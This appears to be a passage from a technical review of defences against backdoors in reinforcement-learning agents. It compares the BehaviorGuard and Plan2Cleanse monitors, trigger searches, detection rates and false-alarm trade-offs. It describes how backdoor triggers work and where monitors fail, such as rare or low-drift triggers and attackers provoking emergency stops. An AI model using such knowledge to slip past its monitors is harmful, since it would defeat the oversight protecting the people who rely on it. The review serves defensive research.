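To decide whether a run contains a backdoor, BehaviorGuard combines the run's average drift score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs cause a false alarm by design. This run-level check is an averaging monitor, even though BehaviorGuard scores every step.

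To protect the agent during a run, BehaviorGuard flags every step whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean steps. After five flagged steps in a row, and until the flags stop, each of the policy's actions has a 50% chance of being replaced with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. This could be a poor choice for driving, because step 300 may fall on a bend in one drive and on a straight in another.

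### Nearly full recovery, but at an unknown attack rate

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on TrojDRL's backdoors in four Atari games. These are the average returns over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
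| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

In three games, the protected policy did better under attack than the unprotected one did without an attack. This is surprising because the defence replaces at most about half of the wrong actions and chooses the replacements by step number. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above 100% to a regularising effect. Another possibility is that the games unfolded in nearly the same way each time, so an action from an earlier run was usually a good one. An independent rerun with more variation between episodes would show how much the result depends on that similarity.

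Yu and colleagues also compared one-step triggers with a four-step trigger, in which a patch moves round the corners of the screen and the bad behaviour starts afterwards. The defence recovered 98% of the lost return with the four-step trigger, and the figures in the table imply an average of 109% with one-step triggers, so the form of the trigger made little difference. But they do not report the attack rate or the number of triggered steps in either test. Because the defence acts only after five consecutive flags, its success suggests that the agents' unusual behaviour lasted for many steps. Yu and colleagues write that the defence is more reliable against sustained drift than against isolated deviations.

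They report detection AUROC values above 0.90 in the Atari games. In three games between simulated robots, they added a measure of how abruptly the drift scores change. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor detected 92% of triggered episodes in You Shall Not Pass, 88% in Sumo and 90% in Run to Goal. Without this measure, it detected 45% to 52%. These rates are for whole episodes, so they are not comparable with PolicyGuard's rates for single steps.

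BehaviorGuard needs the policy's action probabilities, but not its parameters. Calibrating it took about 19 minutes and used 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps. The protected policy then took 16.2 minutes to play 1,000 episodes, 18% longer than the 13.8 minutes the unprotected policy took. Defences that reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy took 1.3 to 6.8 hours in total. Yu and colleagues note that the monitor may need recalibration when conditions change, and they leave for future work attackers who deliberately keep the drift low.

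### Finding the trigger before deployment

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) first searches for the trigger and later checks for it. It treats the search as a planning problem. In a simulator, it tries sequences of actions by an opponent and records how far each one lowers the policy's return. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more trials on the branches that have lowered the return most so far. The defender needs the simulator and the ability to query the policy, but does not need the policy's parameters or clean data.

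Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches per setting, each limited to 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average share of searches that found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers. In the mobile-phone network, the backdoored policy controls a base station, and the trigger is a sequence of signals from one phone.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
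|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (humans) | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 94.6% | 59.5% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Phone network, trigger works fairly often | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% |

The search found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. In a further test with noisy rewards, it made no false discoveries in 100,000 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true rate of false discoveries is probably below 3 in 100,000. This rate applies only to the search. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the runtime check misses a trigger or raises a false alarm. They acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it from different random starting points.

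After deployment, the monitor compares each of the opponent's actions with the triggers it found. If an action is close enough to a known trigger, the monitor simulates the next few steps with different responses and carries out the response with the highest estimated return. In the human-shaped robots' race, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of games under attack without the defence and 53.3% with it. A policy without a backdoor won 47.0%. In the ants' race, the backdoored agent won 31.3% with the defence, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse.

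To search for image triggers, the monitor divides each Atari frame into 49 squares, paints over one square at a time and records whether the policy's action changes. If painting over exactly one of the squares changes the action, that square gets a vote. The monitor later uses the square with the most votes to decide when to replan.

This version can find a patch only after the attacker has shown it. In one test, the trigger appeared in about 10% of 1,000 frames, and the correct square got between 14 and 60 votes, depending on the pattern. For a policy without a backdoor, a single square got 9 votes by chance. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the correct square would get less than one vote per 1,000 frames. Chance votes could then easily outnumber the real ones, however long the monitor collected them, and the patch's location could stay hidden.

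Replanning takes a lot of computation. Each decision required about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots, 600 to 1,000 for the Atari games, and only about 50 for the phone network, where it took 26 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues say this is well within the network's control cycle of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, although it would be too slow for the fastest cycles. They give no times for the robots, which need about 40 times as many simulated steps.

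### Ten false alarms for each true one

Suppose an attacker shows the driving agent a trigger on 1 step in 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of clean steps. In a drive of 1,000 steps, it raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in such systems, and that their rate may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 99% of the driving monitor's alarms would be right.

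PolicyGuard's published rates are much further from this target. At its reported rates for Pong, if a trigger appeared on 1 step in 1,000, it would raise 134 false alarms for each true one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more triggers. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of clean steps would catch between 5% and 13% of triggers, depending on which reported figures are used. It would still raise at least eight false alarms for each true one.

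False alarms limit what a monitor can safely do by itself. If the car made an emergency stop and ended its drive at every alarm, a false-positive rate of 1% per step would end the average clean drive after about 100 steps. The monitor would then do more damage than most attackers. An attacker could also cause a stop by showing the monitor something unusual.

A milder response can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose slowing down briefly reduces the car's reward by 1 point and prevents a crash that would reduce it by 800. The ten false alarms in a drive reduce reward by 10 points, and the monitor saves 760 points on average if the drive contains one trigger. But if only one drive in 1,000 is attacked, false alarms lose 10,000 points for every 760 saved. In this example, the response is worthwhile only if more than about one drive in 76 is attacked, unless the operator considers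 a crash worse than its loss of reward.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where responding to every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. BehaviorGuard also waits for more evidence, responding only after five flags in a row. If flags on clean steps were independent, they would set off the response only about once in 3 million steps. In practice, flags would cluster in situations such as long bends, so false responses would be more common.

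Plan2Cleanse limits the harm from false alarms in another way, by keeping the policy's original action among the options when it replans. If the simulator is accurate, a false alarm mainly wastes computing time.

### Isolated triggers and bursts

None of the three papers tests the same trigger both alone and in a burst. Each has some measurements that allow a comparison, but that comparison is mostly inference.

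PolicyGuard's results come from the first four steps of an unbroken trigger. An isolated trigger is most like the first step, when the monitor has no earlier wrong actions in its history, so the monitor would probably catch fewer isolated triggers than the 75% to 80% in the Q-Inception test. Against a burst, the defender could wait for three flags in four steps before raising an alarm. If errors were independent and occurred at the Pong rates, this rule would still catch 74% of bursts within four steps and would reduce false alarms from 10.1% to 0.4% of the four-step windows checked. The real improvement would be smaller because the monitor's scores depend on the preceding steps, so its errors are not independent.

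BehaviorGuard restored the return of policies under attack, at an unreported attack rate. Under its rule, it would respond to an isolated trigger only if the neighbouring steps also looked unusual. Yu and colleagues find that some backdoored policies have unusual action probabilities even without a trigger, which could supply those extra flags. The verdict on the whole run would not help much either, since one step with a drift score of 44.6 raises the average of a 1,000-step drive by only about 0.04. In a burst of 20 triggers that all cause flags, the first four wrong actions and about half of the other 16 would go through, for an average of 12. That reduction might protect a robot that recovers easily, but BAFFLE's Hopper lost much of its return after only five wrong actions.

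Plan2Cleanse reports the only measurements with one-step triggers at a stated rate. Chen and colleagues showed the agent trigger patches on 25% of steps in Pong and 20% in Breakout. If they chose the steps at random, most triggers were isolated or came in pairs. In Pong, where each episode ended after one point, the defence raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.95, so the agent won 97.5% of the points. In Breakout, it raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 without an attack. Since the monitor needs only one match to respond, it should handle a known trigger equally well at much lower rates. A burst would force it to replan at every step, which might be too slow outside a simulator. If the earlier search missed the trigger, the monitor would miss it too, whether it appeared alone or in a burst.
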